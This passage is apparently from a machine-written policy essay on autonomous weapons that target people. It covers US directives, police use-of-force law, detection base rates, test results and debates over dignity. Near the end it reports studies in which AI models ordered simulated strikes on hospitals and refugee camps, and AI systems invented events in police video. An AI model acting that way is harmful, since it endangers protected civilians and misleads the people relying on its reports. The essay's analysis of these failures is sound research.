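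The withdrawals are a bad sign for a treaty on autonomous weapons that target people. Governments near a powerful neighbour gave up a ban they had kept for years, and a gun or drone that can distinguish people from animals is more useful to them than a mine. But they gave formal notice and waited six months, which they probably would not have done if the ban had not restrained them. After talks in Geneva produced only the weaker protocol, the governments that wanted a full ban on mines negotiated the mine convention elsewhere. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same, though probably without the United States and Russia.

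### The Pentagon's directive and its dispute with Anthropic

The best-known national guideline is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Both versions require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Neither bans autonomous weapons that select people as targets, although people often read the 2012 version as banning them.

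The misunderstanding comes from a list of weapons that do not need special approval. In 2012 the list included autonomous weapons under human supervision that defend occupied bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". A gun that shot down incoming rockets could therefore go through ordinary procurement. A gun that shot at people running towards the same base was still allowed if senior officials approved it before development began and again before troops received it.

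The 2023 version drops the phrase about humans and limits the same exemption to "materiel targets", meaning equipment, so a weapon that targets people must still pass the senior review. It also exempts supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed craft, again only against equipment. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review for urgent military need. Sari (2026), an academic paper on how autonomous weapons select targets, cites the 2023 version, and Fakti.bg's report of September 2026 likewise treats it as the current rule.

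The directive gives some protection to a person who poses no danger, because senior officials have to consider a weapon that might kill him before anyone builds it. But it doesn't require that targets pose a threat, so the officials could approve a weapon that attacks sleeping soldiers. It is also internal policy, which the department can rewrite without asking Congress or other governments.

In 2026 Anthropic, a supplier of AI to the Pentagon, tried to set a stricter limit by seeking assurances that the military would not use its Claude AI models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026). The military had meanwhile used the company's AI extensively. According to Fakti.bg,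 the AI helped American forces find and destroy nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. That figure does not show whether any of the weapons were autonomous.

The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel measure under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation 2–1, accepting the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reported that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. The cases concerned how the government may treat a supplier, so the judges did not have to decide whether a machine may select and kill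 a person.

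## Where does the comparison with police use of force break down?

The Geneva text is about war, but the most developed rules on when a state agent may kill someone come from policing. Courts have applied these rules to many deaths, asking each time whether the person killed had endangered anyone's life. The rules also apply by default, since a government that wants the wider permissions of war must show that there was an armed conflict and that the shot was part of it. It therefore seems natural to hold machines to the police rules, much as courts held the owners of spring guns to the rules on shooting in person.

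UN human-rights bodies have broadly taken this view. In its general comment on the right to life, the Human Rights Committee advised states not to develop or use autonomous weapons, in war or in peace, unless they can establish that such use respects that right. Its 2020 comment on peaceful assembly is stricter and says that weapons able to kill without meaningful human intervention "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly". Heyns and another UN expert, Maina Kiai, wrote in 2016 that police at demonstrations should personally control the release of force. In a 2014 report to the UN, Heyns had asked whether police could lawfully use autonomous weapons at all, even ones that fire something less deadly than bullets. Amnesty International (2014) supported a ban that would include less-lethal robots.

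These comments and reports are not treaties, and the general comment on the right to life does not rule out a machine if a government can show that it complies with that right. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that no machine could comply, because it would fail the tests of necessity, proportionality and last resort. But the police rules were written for officers who can be hurt, can talk and can go to prison, so some of those rules suit a machine poorly even if its sensors are excellent.

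### A machine has no life to defend

Peter Asaro, who studies robotics and ethics, says in Stanford CIS's *A New York Lawmaker Wants to Ban Police Use of Armed Robots* that police officers who kill someone almost always argue that they were defending themselves. That argument doesn't apply to a machine because, in Asaro's words, "a robot has no right to self-defense".

Felix, the officer on the car's doorsill in the American case, could reasonably fear for his life, but a robot clinging to the same car would have risked only damage to itself. Since police may not kill to protect property, they could not kill a man to stop him from smashing a robot with a hammer if he was threatening nobody. Brehm makes the same point about sentry guns, which remove the danger to guards and therefore a main justification for deadly force.

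The police may still use force to defend other people. If a robot is blocking the door of a hospital ward and a gunman starts shooting at it, the patients inside may be in danger. To justify killing the gunman, someone would have to show that the patients were in danger, and damage to the robot would only be evidence of that.

A machine can also wait longer before using force. An officer who sees a man reach into his jacket may have to guess what he will pull out. If only a machine is within range, it can wait to see, and the worst result is a broken machine. Force that an officer reasonably thought necessary may therefore be unnecessary for a robot in the same situation, which makes the police test stricter for the robot.

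People who favour police robots see their great advantage as keeping officers out of danger. The Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from technology, points out that officers who are in danger, or believe they are, can panic and overreact. It suggests this may have happened when a policeman killed Philando Castile, a motorist, in July 2016. Duck of Minerva, a blog on world politics, describes a related argument that remote operators can take in more information and choose less deadly force. The law professor Elizabeth Joh, in *Policing Police Robots*, thinks robots might make arrests and searches safer for both suspects and officers, but adds that nobody has systematically addressed the legal questions.

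Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, accepted that machines in war may avoid mistakes, and even atrocities, that people commit out of fear, fatigue or revenge. He thought it would be unfair to demand perfection from machines when soldiers break the rules so often. He still opposed letting them decide alone, on grounds of dignity. In policing, though, most of the benefit of using a machine comes from keeping the officer out of danger. A remotely controlled robot does that too, so its operator can be patient and still decide whether to shoot.

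### The robot bomb in Dallas

Almost all police robots today are remotely controlled or unarmed. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) discusses defining a robot as any machine that senses the world, processes what it senses and acts on it, which would include a drone with a pilot on the ground. Spagnolo (2017), in *Human rights implications of autonomous weapon systems in domestic law enforcement*, notes that American police forces have received many robots through a programme that passes on surplus military equipment. The forces use these robots mainly for bomb disposal, and sometimes to look inside a building before officers go in.

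Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot to kill Micah Johnson, who had shot dead five officers on 7 July 2016 at the end of a protest against police violence and then taken cover in a college building. After hours of negotiation failed, police fixed about a pound of explosive to the robot, drove it up to the wall he was hiding behind and set off the charge. The police chief said any other course would have exposed his officers to grave danger. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers.

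Dallas shows how a robot changes the argument about necessity, though it is no precedent for autonomous weapons, because a person steered the robot and detonated the bomb. Johnson was heavily armed, had just murdered five people and had said he wanted to kill more, so he was plainly a threat to anyone he could see. But the danger the chief described was largely the danger of going in to get him. Once police could send a robot instead, they needed to explain why it had to carry a bomb that would almost certainly kill him, and why they could not have kept waiting. There may have been good answers, since nobody knew whether he had planted explosives, as he claimed, and a siege in a city centre is dangerous while it lasts. If Heyns is right that a bomb is intentional lethal force, police would have to show that killing him was strictly unavoidable to protect life.

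Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by the Future of Life Institute, was less troubled by the Dallas killing, an extreme case with few good options, than by the possibility that such killings might become routine. Asaro offers a precedent. American police created SWAT teams, their heavily armed units, for bank robberies and armed riots, and now use them mostly to serve drug warrants, as many as 60,000 times a year. The comparison is imperfect because a SWAT raid need not kill anyone, but it shows how equipment bought for rare emergencies can end up in everyday use.

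### San Francisco changes its mind

California requires police forces to get approval from local elected officials for their policies on military equipment, including robots. In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use robots to kill when lives were at imminent risk and the danger outweighed any other option. The police said they had no plans to put guns on robots but wanted the option of sending one in with explosives. A week later, after protests, the board prohibited the practice and sent the question back to a committee.

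As written, the first policy was close to the international standard, since it required an imminent risk to life. But it also counted risks to officers, which using a robot is supposed to remove. The board would have done better to ask why the officers could not stay back.

State laws mostly concern drones. North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015, but police could still arm them with tear gas or Tasers because legislators had narrowed the original bill. Virginia forbids police to deploy any weaponised drones. These laws don't distinguish between piloted and autonomous drones. They would not have covered the robot in Dallas, because it ran along the ground.

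The Policing Project, a research group at New York University's law school, proposes a rule that avoids this gap. Under it, police could not arm any robot for use against a person, use any robot in a way reasonably likely to kill or injure someone, or use one to physically threaten people. The second prohibition matters most because the Dallas robot was not built as a weapon. The rule would also bar police from using a robot in these ways in the rare case where doing so might save a hostage.

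### Heyns's hostage-taker

Heyns wanted fully autonomous weapons kept out of policing, yet he gave the best example of a machine that might be justified in firing. In his example, a gunman holding a hostage shows himself for a fraction of a second, too briefly for a police sniper to react, but a weapon that recognised his face could fire in time. Brehm quotes Heyns as describing a complex situation in which a human mind cannot process all the information quickly enough.

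An autonomous system has no right of self-defence, but this does not matter when it shoots a gunman to protect a hostage. The shot may also meet the test of last resort if negotiation has failed and the gunman is about to kill. Brehm leaves open the possibility of such a shot, but only if the system operates within a very narrow space and time, people actively supervise it throughout, and they can guarantee that it will hit the right man. She mentions people it might mistake for the gunman, such as hostages he forces to carry a weapon and relatives who look like him.

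Under those conditions, officers have identified a particular man and decided that his threat to the hostage justifies killing him. The machine controls only the timing. Such a machine is closer to the drones in Ukraine that stay locked on a target their operator has picked than to a gun that searches for dangerous people. The example therefore gives little support for letting machines determine who is a threat.

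Letting a machine choose even just the moment to fire is risky. A gunman who decides to surrender has to show himself, so his face in a doorway may be the first sign of it that anyone sees. A weapon that fires when it detects his face would kill him just as he stopped being a danger. It would also have to check his hands and the hostage's position, and the more it checks in that half-second, the more of the judgement passes from the officers to the machine.

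### Warning, persuading, arresting

Under police rules, officers should try other methods before they shoot, and Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine could use those methods. Officers calm people by appealing to their reason, feelings and interests. They can notice a tone of voice or an expression that makes a threatening gesture look less serious. People may also behave oddly in front of an armed machine because they do not know what they are supposed to do, and its software could misclassify their fear as aggression.

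Some of the claims that machines cannot communicate with people or read their behaviour are already dated. Spagnolo reports that South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun could issue spoken warnings and recognise a person dropping a weapon and raising his hands, and AI systems now hold fluent conversations in many languages. A machine that speaks the intruder's language may give a better warning than a frightened conscript who does not. Human Rights Watch predicts that machines will probably never read people as well as people do. That prediction is also hard to support, because it rests mostly on what machines lack, such as emotions, and because police officers misread people too.

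A harder problem is whether a gunman would believe a machine's promise. When a negotiator says "come out and nobody will shoot you," the gunman can weigh the offer because a person is giving his word and has colleagues who will keep it. He can trust a machine's promise only as much as he trusts whoever runs the machine. He might trust it more than he trusts the local police, or not at all. Until someone has tested this with people in real distress, a police force could not honestly say that its machine had exhausted every means of persuasion.

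Demonstrations are especially hard to judge. Peaceful protesters may push and shove, cover their faces, or carry gas masks and mock weapons, and some of the people throwing punches may be defending themselves against counter-demonstrators. Human Rights Watch thinks that telling these groups apart takes knowledge of local politics and the mood in the street that nobody can program in advance. Police officers also get this wrong, but they can withdraw, talk to the organisers and try again.

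Many machines cannot arrest anyone, but that does not permit them to shoot sooner. When Hymon could not catch Garner, the law required him to let Garner go, and a machine that can never catch anybody is in Hymon's position every time. Most armed machines also cannot help the person they have shot. Presenting his 2014 report to a committee of the UN General Assembly, Heyns said that even remotely controlled systems "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do", including assisting people who need help (UN News, *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights*).

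### Nobody to put on trial

An officer who kills unlawfully can go to prison, and knowing this gives him a reason to hold back. The threat of prison can't deter a machine, so the people who built it, approved it or switched it on have to be punished instead. Human Rights Watch thinks they often won't be, because it would be hard to convict an operator for the unpredictable act of a system he could not understand, and victims would face legal obstacles in suing its developers.

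The convictions of East Germany's leaders show that this gap is not inevitable, but Streletz and Kessler knew exactly what their devices did. It would be harder to convict an official who bought a system after honest tests and was told that it recognised weapons reliably, if it then shot a man holding an umbrella.

The law on honest mistakes is also hard to apply to machines. It excused the soldiers in Gibraltar because of what they believed, but a machine has no belief for a court to examine. The person who activated it had never heard of the victim and so had no belief about them. In *Ceballos*, the court refused to excuse the owner of a trap gun in that position. An international court would more likely treat the death as a failure of planning, as in *McCann*, and hold the state responsible even though no individual was guilty.

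A machine may leave better evidence than a person would. The inquiry into Kakoulli's death had to choose between the accounts of soldiers defending their own conduct and of a witness more than 400 metres away, whereas a sentry gun could have stored video of his hands. But the video would not show why the software classed him as a target. Brehm wants the people involved to be able to explain that reasoning in each case.

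### Where nobody can make an arrest

So far, the police rules have become stricter or harder to satisfy when applied to a machine instead of an officer. In war, it may be impossible for either a machine or a person to follow them, because they depend on the state largely controlling the place. Police can close a street, wait until morning, come back with a warrant, or look for a burglar at home if he gets away. An army has none of these options against an enemy regiment thirty kilometres behind the front, so under the police rules it could hardly attack at all.

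Gloria Gaggioli and Robert Kolb, two legal scholars whom Brehm discusses, use this difference to decide which rules apply. In their view, the rules on fighting displace the police rules when the people attacked are lawful targets, the violence is intense and the state lacks enough control over those people to arrest them. They mean control over the person, so a state can have it even on ground its army does not hold. For example, special forces who surround one man in an isolated house could have enough control to arrest him.

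Many participants at a 2012 ICRC meeting of experts disagreed. They thought the main question was the status or conduct of the person attacked, and most participants did not regard control over the area as decisive. On their view, an enemy soldier is a lawful target wherever he is. A machine guarding a quiet stretch of fence could then lawfully shoot him even when, on the other view, it would have to let a patrol arrest him.

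A case from the Cyprus ceasefire line supports the stricter view. In June 1996, an unarmed Greek-Cypriot guardsman was killed after he crossed the line in uniform to greet his Turkish counterpart. Brehm reads the European Court's judgment as showing that the authorities still had to ask whether killing him was absolutely necessary, even though he was a uniformed soldier of the other side. There had been little fighting there for two decades, so the case is weaker evidence about an active front.

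Makers of sentry guns have most confidently assumed the opposite at South Korea's border, where a Samsung engineer said that "when you cross the line, you're automatically an enemy". Yet North Koreans have crossed it to defect, and at least one South Korean civilian has crossed the other way. Brehm doubts that one can simply assume the rules on fighting govern a sentry gun, even between countries that are formally still at war.

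### Who decides which rules apply?

Brehm argues that whether a machine is at war depends on what people intended. The laws of war govern force designed to help one side of an armed conflict against the other. A machine has no such purpose of its own, so a court has to look at the purpose of the people who activated it.

Suppose a country sets up an automatic gun on its border in peacetime to stop smugglers, and the gun kills a foreign patrol. According to Brehm, no war has legally begun, because nobody meant to start one, and the police rules govern the killings. The other country might still take them for an attack and shoot back. The same rules apply during a war to a gun that soldiers install to keep people out of a power station or inside a prison camp, because its shots do not become part of the fighting merely because there is fighting elsewhere.

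If soldiers switch the gun on to fight the enemy, its later shots presumably count as part of the fighting. But once the army controls a situation well enough to warn people, hold them back and arrest them, the rules for police use of force apply again. A gun set to fire on attackers in the morning may face looters or refugees by the evening. Brehm therefore concludes that people must follow events closely enough to notice the change and adjust the gun.

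Under this argument, a government cannot decide afterwards that whatever its machine did was an act of war. But the argument relies heavily on purpose, which is easy to claim. A commander can log "defence against enemy attack" each time he turns on a gun, even if most of the people it encounters are farmers. Effective protection has to come from facts he does not control, namely whether there is an armed conflict and whether his troops could have arrested the person.

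Some writers have suggested programming machines to follow the police rules everywhere, so that mistakes about the law would err on the side of caution. Brehm doubts that software can contain a body of law. She also notes that police rules are not stricter in every respect. They permit force against anyone when it is absolutely necessary, while the laws of war protect some groups from direct attack even then. Still, following police rules would prevent a machine that guards a fence from making the most common error, which is treating a trespasser as an enemy soldier.

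### The strikes on suspected drug boats

Since September 2025, American forces have been destroying boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that the government says carry drugs. By the end of that year, they had killed more than 100 people. People chose the boats and ordered the strikes, but the dispute over which rules applied would be the same if a machine had chosen the boats.

President Trump's administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, and it called the boat crews unlawful combatants. The administration argues that the cartels are armed and organised, and that their drugs kill far more Americans than most enemies ever have. Volker Türk, the UN's human-rights chief, replied in October 2025 that no one on the boats appeared to pose an imminent threat to anyone's life. He considered the strikes extrajudicial killings and called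 for them to stop.

Türk has the better argument. Most lawyers hold that an armed conflict between a state and a group requires organised parties and violence of some intensity between them. Smuggling cocaine is a serious crime that leads to deaths, but a crew at sea is not attacking anyone, and any overdose would come months later, after several more choices. Brehm cites the view that a government may not create an armed conflict by escalating its own force. The American position would allow this if the strikes themselves counted as the fighting. The United States could also rely on its position that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does not bind its forces abroad, but the customary ban on arbitrary killing applies to every state independently of the treaty.

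Arrest was often possible, too. For years the US Coast Guard has stopped suspected smugglers by shooting out their engines and detaining the crew. After a strike in October 2025 left two survivors, the navy picked them up and the government sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they were dangerous enemies. Two men also survived the first strike, on 2 September, and were clinging to the wreckage when a further attack killed them. The administration defended that attack as lawful, but even the laws of war protect shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting, so those deaths are difficult to justify under either the laws of war or the rules on police use of force.

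Heyns warned in 2013 that governments might use autonomous weapons in "wars" against drugs. A drone that searched for fast boats with several outboard engines could have sunk many of the same vessels. Better cameras would not have made the killings lawful. They might have provided a correct count of the crew and packages and still shown nobody on board who was about to hurt anyone.

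## How sure must a system be, and is accuracy enough?

Police may shoot someone who is about to kill, and soldiers may usually shoot an enemy, but a machine can never identify such a person with certainty. It has a sensor reading and an estimate of how likely that reading is to indicate a threat or, in war, a lawful target. How high the estimate must be depends partly on how many dangerous people are present and on what anyone would lose by waiting.

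### A good detector at a busy gate

Suppose 10,000 people walk past a detector at the gate of a base, and 10 of them are attackers. The detector catches 95% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag nine or ten attackers and about 100 harmless people, so only about 9% of the people it flags are attackers. A gun that fired at everyone flagged would kill more than ten harmless people for every attacker.

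Statisticians call the share of attackers in the crowd the base rate. When it is low, even a small error rate produces more false alarms than correct ones. If half the people at the gate were attackers, about 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A buyer who knows only the error rates therefore cannot tell how likely a flagged person is to be an attacker.

Engineers would have to cut false alarms from one harmless person in 100 to about one in 20,000 for 95% of the people flagged at this gate to be attackers. If they added a second detector with the same error rates, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 90% of the people flagged by both would be attackers. But two cameras are likely to make the same mistake, such as taking a spade on a man's shoulder for a weapon.

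The base rate of attackers is probably much lower at a border fence in peacetime than at this gate. Months may pass without an attacker, and every alarm in those months is false. In a trench that the enemy is known to hold, the main concern is that the system will fail to recognize that a soldier is wounded or surrendering.

### What waiting is worth

A guard who is unsure can often wait a few seconds and see more. A second invented example shows when waiting is worth the risk. Let *p* be the chance that the person is a threat, *d* the chance that a real attacker succeeds during the wait, *K* the loss from killing a harmless person, and *L* the loss from a successful attack. Assume that waiting reveals whether the person is a threat, and that the guard can then stop any attacker who has not yet succeeded.

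Shooting now risks killing a harmless person, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *K*. Waiting risks a successful attack, so its expected loss is *p* × *d* × *L*. Shooting now has the lower expected loss if and only if *p* exceeds *K*/(*K* + *dL*).

| Chance that a real attacker succeeds during the wait (*d*) | Certainty needed if an attack is as bad as killing one harmless person | Certainty needed if an attack is 20 times as bad |
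|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 5% |
| 50% | 67% | 9% |
| 5% | 95% | 50% |
| 1% | 99% | 83% |
| 0% | Never enough | Never enough |

If waiting costs nothing, the guard should wait however suspicious the person looks, because a few more seconds will settle the matter for free.

*d* depends partly on how imminent the danger is. If an attack is hours away, police will usually have other chances to prevent it, so *d* is close to zero. If a man is raising a gun at a hostage, *d* is high. The formula also gives some support to the looser reading of imminence, because *d* can be high whenever there will be no other chance to stop an attack. But in that case both *d* and *p* are predictions.

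Using a machine can also change *L*. When only a robot is in danger, *L* is the robot's price, so the system must be close to 100% certain before it acts.

The model counts the death of a real attacker as no loss, even if police could have arrested him a minute later. It also assumes that waiting will provide more information, which is untrue if the sensor's readings will be no better in a minute.

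The right-hand column has a more serious problem. Suppose each attacker at the gate carried a bomb that would kill 20 people, and any delay would let it go off. The certainty needed would be about 5%, so the formula would support shooting all 109 people, even though about 100 of them are harmless. Police rules would not allow that, because they require a judgement about each person. Brehm concludes that this requirement leaves extremely little room under human-rights law for targeting people by category. The formula is therefore more useful for showing when a shot is too hasty than when one is justified.

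### How much doubt should stop a weapon?

The laws of war require attackers to presume that a person of doubtful status is a civilian, but do not specify how much doubt is enough. Schmitt and Thurnher, in *Out of the loop*, interpret the standard as the doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. They expect engineers could build a comparable threshold into an autonomous weapon and let people adjust it to the circumstances. A commander might, for instance, demand more certainty in a town than in open desert.

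An explicit threshold has advantages because people can look it up beforehand, and after a killing, investigators could find out what threshold a commander had set and ask why. A frightened conscript also has some level of doubt at which he holds his fire, but nobody can find out what it is, before or after he kills someone.

But a threshold works only if the probability compared with it is accurate. Suppose engineers tested the detector from the gate on pictures in which half the people were attackers. They would find that 99% of its alarms were correct, and might program it to report 99% certainty whenever it raised one. If a commander at the gate then set a cautious threshold of 95%, the weapon would fire at all 109 people. To avoid this, someone has to estimate how common attackers are where the weapon will operate, and revise the estimate when conditions change.

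A weapon that fires often can kill many harmless people even if its confidence estimates are correct. Of 1,000 people it was exactly 95% sure were attackers, about 50 would be harmless. If the confidence required to fire is adjustable, a commander who has lost soldiers can also easily lower it so that fewer attackers get through.

### What tests have found

A search of recent technical papers found no test of how often a machine recognises surrender, or of how well it distinguishes people whom soldiers may attack from people they must spare. Armies may have run such tests and kept the results secret.

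Most published work concerns simpler tasks. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested only whether publicly available software could find persons and vehicles in military images. Cars and buses were in the same class as tanks, so a perfect score would not show that the software could tell a school bus from a lawful target.

Other researchers are trying to detect weapons. The detector in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) was trained partly on pictures of phones, wallets, banknotes and cards, so that it would not misclassify them as weapons. It puts guns, blades and blunt objects into a single class. Such a detector could find a shotgun on a farmer's shoulder, but it could not determine whether he means to use it on anyone. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and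 Weapon Appearance* (2025) leaves distinguishing threatening from non-threatening poses, and aggressors from victims, to future research.

The most relevant recent test of how machines interpret encounters between people is *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026), which tested four AI systems on 27 recordings (118 minutes in all) from British police body cameras. Eight of the recordings showed officers facing someone with a knife, hammer or similar weapon. In two, the person officers restrained turned out to be the victim. The systems had to list what happened and when, choosing from 16 types of event, such as an assault on an officer or the use of a Taser.

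Between 13.6% and 29.5% of the events each system reported had no support in the footage. The researchers' own system had the lowest rate, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from February 2026, had a rate of 14.2%. Another AI model judged which events were unsupported, and it agreed with human reviewers on 96 of 100 sample events. All four systems were worst at detecting events in recordings full of shouting or crowd noise, which is a worrying weakness if they are to be used at demonstrations.

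Mustafa and Husain did not break the results down by type of event, so these figures are not error rates for recognising an armed person. News outlets had published most of the recordings, which were more dramatic than ordinary police work. The systems were also summarising recorded video, not deciding whether to shoot. Still, the researchers count an invented act of aggression by a suspect among the worst errors such a system could make. In a written report, a reviewer might catch that error before it did harm.

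Two simulations tested whether AI models would attack the wrong things, although the targets were aircraft rather than people. In one of them, *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (Acharya, Goyette and colleagues, 2026), three models directed four robots guarding an area. The models saw a picture of each approaching object and had to decide whether it was a hostile drone, a civilian drone or a bird. In 240 games they sent a robot after a bird at most once. They had much more trouble with civilian drones that resembled hostile ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash sent robots after these civilian drones 134 times in 80 games.

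A stronger model did much better in a later simulation. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in command of four defending drones. It assigned a defender to a bird or civilian drone in only 2 of the 361 decision rounds in which one was visible. Three teams that used a cheaper model each lost three to five of their 20 defenders over five games in collisions with harmless aircraft.

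The researchers then replaced the pictures of the intruders with pictures of drones made from stuffed birds. GPT-6.1 Sol now did not pursue intruders in about 60% of its decisions about them, up from 1% or 16%, depending on its role. Three of the four pictures made the disguise fairly obvious, since two showed the drone in somebody's hand and one showed it on an office desk. Adding a one-sentence warning that intruders might be disguised as birds reduced the figures for the two roles to 0% and 25%.

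Here the disguise protected attackers, but appearance can also make a machine see a weapon where there is none. Ullah and colleagues recall an earlier experiment in which an image classifier consistently mistook a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle. In a real weapon, failing to recognize an attacker lets the attacker through, while mistaking a harmless person for a threat kills that person. Warning a machine about disguises makes it more suspicious of birds and could also make it more suspicious of civilians.

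Both simulations were easier than guarding a real boundary. The pictures were clear reference photographs, and hostile aircraft were common. Each object in the first simulation had a 70% chance of being hostile, and the second had four intruders for every three harmless aircraft. The simulation also paused while GPT-6.1 Sol answered, which took a median of 5.7 seconds. That delay would matter little for a robot watching a distant figure, but the model would be too slow to shoot a hostage-taker who appears for a fraction of a second.

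A machine may also recognise a protected target and attack it anyway. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which AI models played the governments of six imaginary countries. The models chose from a menu of 30 actions, including talks, strikes on military bases, and strikes on a refugee camp and a hospital. Gemini 2.5 ordered at least one strike on a civilian target in about a sixth of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA 3.1 in two-thirds. The menu named each target, so these attacks were not failures of recognition. The models are now old, and a fixed menu poorly represents the choices a government has. But the results show why a weapon that identifies targets perfectly would also need to refrain reliably from attacking protected ones.

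### Could machines be more restrained than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued for years that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers, though not perfectly. Soldiers can act out of fear or revenge, while a robot need not be programmed to value its own survival. Arkin has proposed fitting robots with an "ethical governor", software that would block any shot forbidden by the laws of war or by the army's own orders. If this worked, he argues, the robots would save civilian lives. He has also supported a moratorium on such weapons until they can meet that standard.

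Heyns gives a good example of what Arkin has in mind. A soldier meets a stranger who may be a fighter or a civilian, and shoots at once for fear of dying. A ground robot could move closer for a better look, and fire only if the stranger fired first. Heyns accepts that, over many such encounters, robots that shoot second could save a great number of lives.

Here *L* is only the price of a robot, so Arkin's argument and the arithmetic of waiting lead to the same policy. A robot that follows this policy, like the weapon Sparrow discusses that attacks only forces that are firing, would spare almost everyone who poses no danger. But someone who shoots at the robot may not be an enemy fighter, since a farmer might fire at an armed machine that entered his yard at night. The policy also doesn't protect people from an attacker's first shot, so an army defending a crowded barracks would probably not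 accept it.

Arkin's central claim is a prediction about performance, and the published evidence does not yet support it. Neither the police-video test nor the two drone simulations measured how well people would have done the same task. Matching soldiers would also be a low standard, since their poor record is one of Arkin's main reasons for wanting robots. Heyns suggests a blind comparison in which experts try to tell whether a machine or a person carried out each attack. But he thinks machines should face closer scrutiny than the average soldier, much as airlines have to be safer than motorists. He also notes that soldiers usually judge one another and tend to be lenient.

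Another reason to ask more of machines is that many of them can share one fault. A soldier who cannot tell a crutch from a rifle endangers the people he meets, but the same fault in a weapon's software is present in every copy until someone notices and fixes it.

### The argument from dignity

Heyns would forbid autonomous weapons to operate without meaningful human control even if they became more accurate than soldiers and hit only people whom an army may legally attack.

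Heyns argues, first, that such killings are arbitrary because the person who programs or activates the weapon decides to kill in advance and in the abstract. He draws on Peter Asaro, who holds that people have no authority to kill without thinking about it and so cannot delegate that authority to a machine. Heyns compares the decision to a mandatory death sentence, which human-rights bodies reject because the legislature has condemned people whose cases no judge has weighed. He also cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down. The court held, among other things, that this would violate the dignity of the people on board.

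His other reason concerns the target's dignity. Dignity requires taking each person seriously as an irreplaceable individual, and in his view an algorithm reduces its target to an object to destroy. The target also loses any chance of appealing to the attacker's humanity. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler came upon a damaged Allied bomber and escorted it to safety, though he could easily have shot it down. Before a soldier kills, the law must allow it and the soldier must also think it warranted. Heyns says that an autonomous weapon removes the second requirement.

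He concedes that people under attack in modern war rarely have a real chance to plead for their lives. But he thinks even a slight hope of mercy matters, and that everyone's dignity suffers from knowing that a machine might one day kill them. The people in whose name the weapon kills also lose the chance to make the moral choice themselves.

### What critics say about dignity

The obvious objection is that a soldier killed by a missile is dead whether a person or a machine launched it. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, in *Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?* (2016), doubts that it matters to the victims whether a person or a machine controls the weapon. Amanda Sharkey, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019), accepts that these weapons can violate dignity in several ways, but points out that other weapons do too. She also thinks "dignity"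 has too many meanings to be the only basis for the case against them, and finds arguments about the laws of war and international stability more convincing.

These objections are strong against the claim that the target becomes an object. A gunner who shells a map reference thirty kilometres away does not take anyone there seriously as an individual, and the people there cannot appeal to him. If dignity forbids autonomous weapons for this reason, it seems to forbid much of modern artillery too.

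The argument about arbitrary killing has a similar difficulty. Heyns requires human deliberation at some point before an attack, but not necessarily for every release of force. He would accept a weapon that entered a building to kill one commander whom a person had identified, provided it struck soon after someone sent it in. A commander who sends a weapon into a trench for ten minutes has also deliberated, but about a place rather than a particular person. Much of the dispute is therefore about how specific the decision must be. One could also argue that software is less arbitrary than soldiers because it treats similar cases alike. Heyns replies that war rarely presents the same case twice, and that consistency is not good in itself, since genocide can be consistent.

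The most damaging objection to Heyns's position concerns civilians. If autonomous weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers, banning them would mean that some civilians died so that enemy soldiers could be killed by people. Heyns acknowledges the dilemma and answers that human rights do not always favour the option that saves most lives. Torture, for example, remains forbidden even if it would reveal where a bomb is. But torture is wrong whoever commits it, while the attacks in question would be lawful if a soldier carried them out, which weakens the comparison. Heyns would have to show that replacing the soldier with a machine wrongs the target badly enough to justify the extra civilian deaths, and losing a remote chance of a soldier's mercy does not seem a serious enough wrong.

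The legal basis for a right to dignity is also uneven. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights expressly protects dignity, but the European Convention on Human Rights does not list it as a right.

The argument about mercy is more persuasive when applied to people who pose no danger. Stigler had a legal right to shoot, as Robert Graves did when he saw the German bathing, so greater accuracy would not have protected either of their enemies. An army could program its weapons to spare bathing, sleeping and unarmed soldiers, and such a rule might save more of them than the occasional reluctant marksman. Heyns fears that the arms market will instead produce weapons that use all the force the law allows. He is probably right, since a government gains little militarily by sparing such soldiers.

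## Which lesser actions may a system take on its own?

A system may not need to shoot an intruder if it can sound an alarm, close a gate or follow him with a camera. Mistakes in these lesser actions are usually reversible, so there is a better case for letting the system act without human approval. The strength of that case depends on what happens to the person, because even a usually harmless action, such as locking a door, can kill people in a fire.

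### Warning, blocking and following

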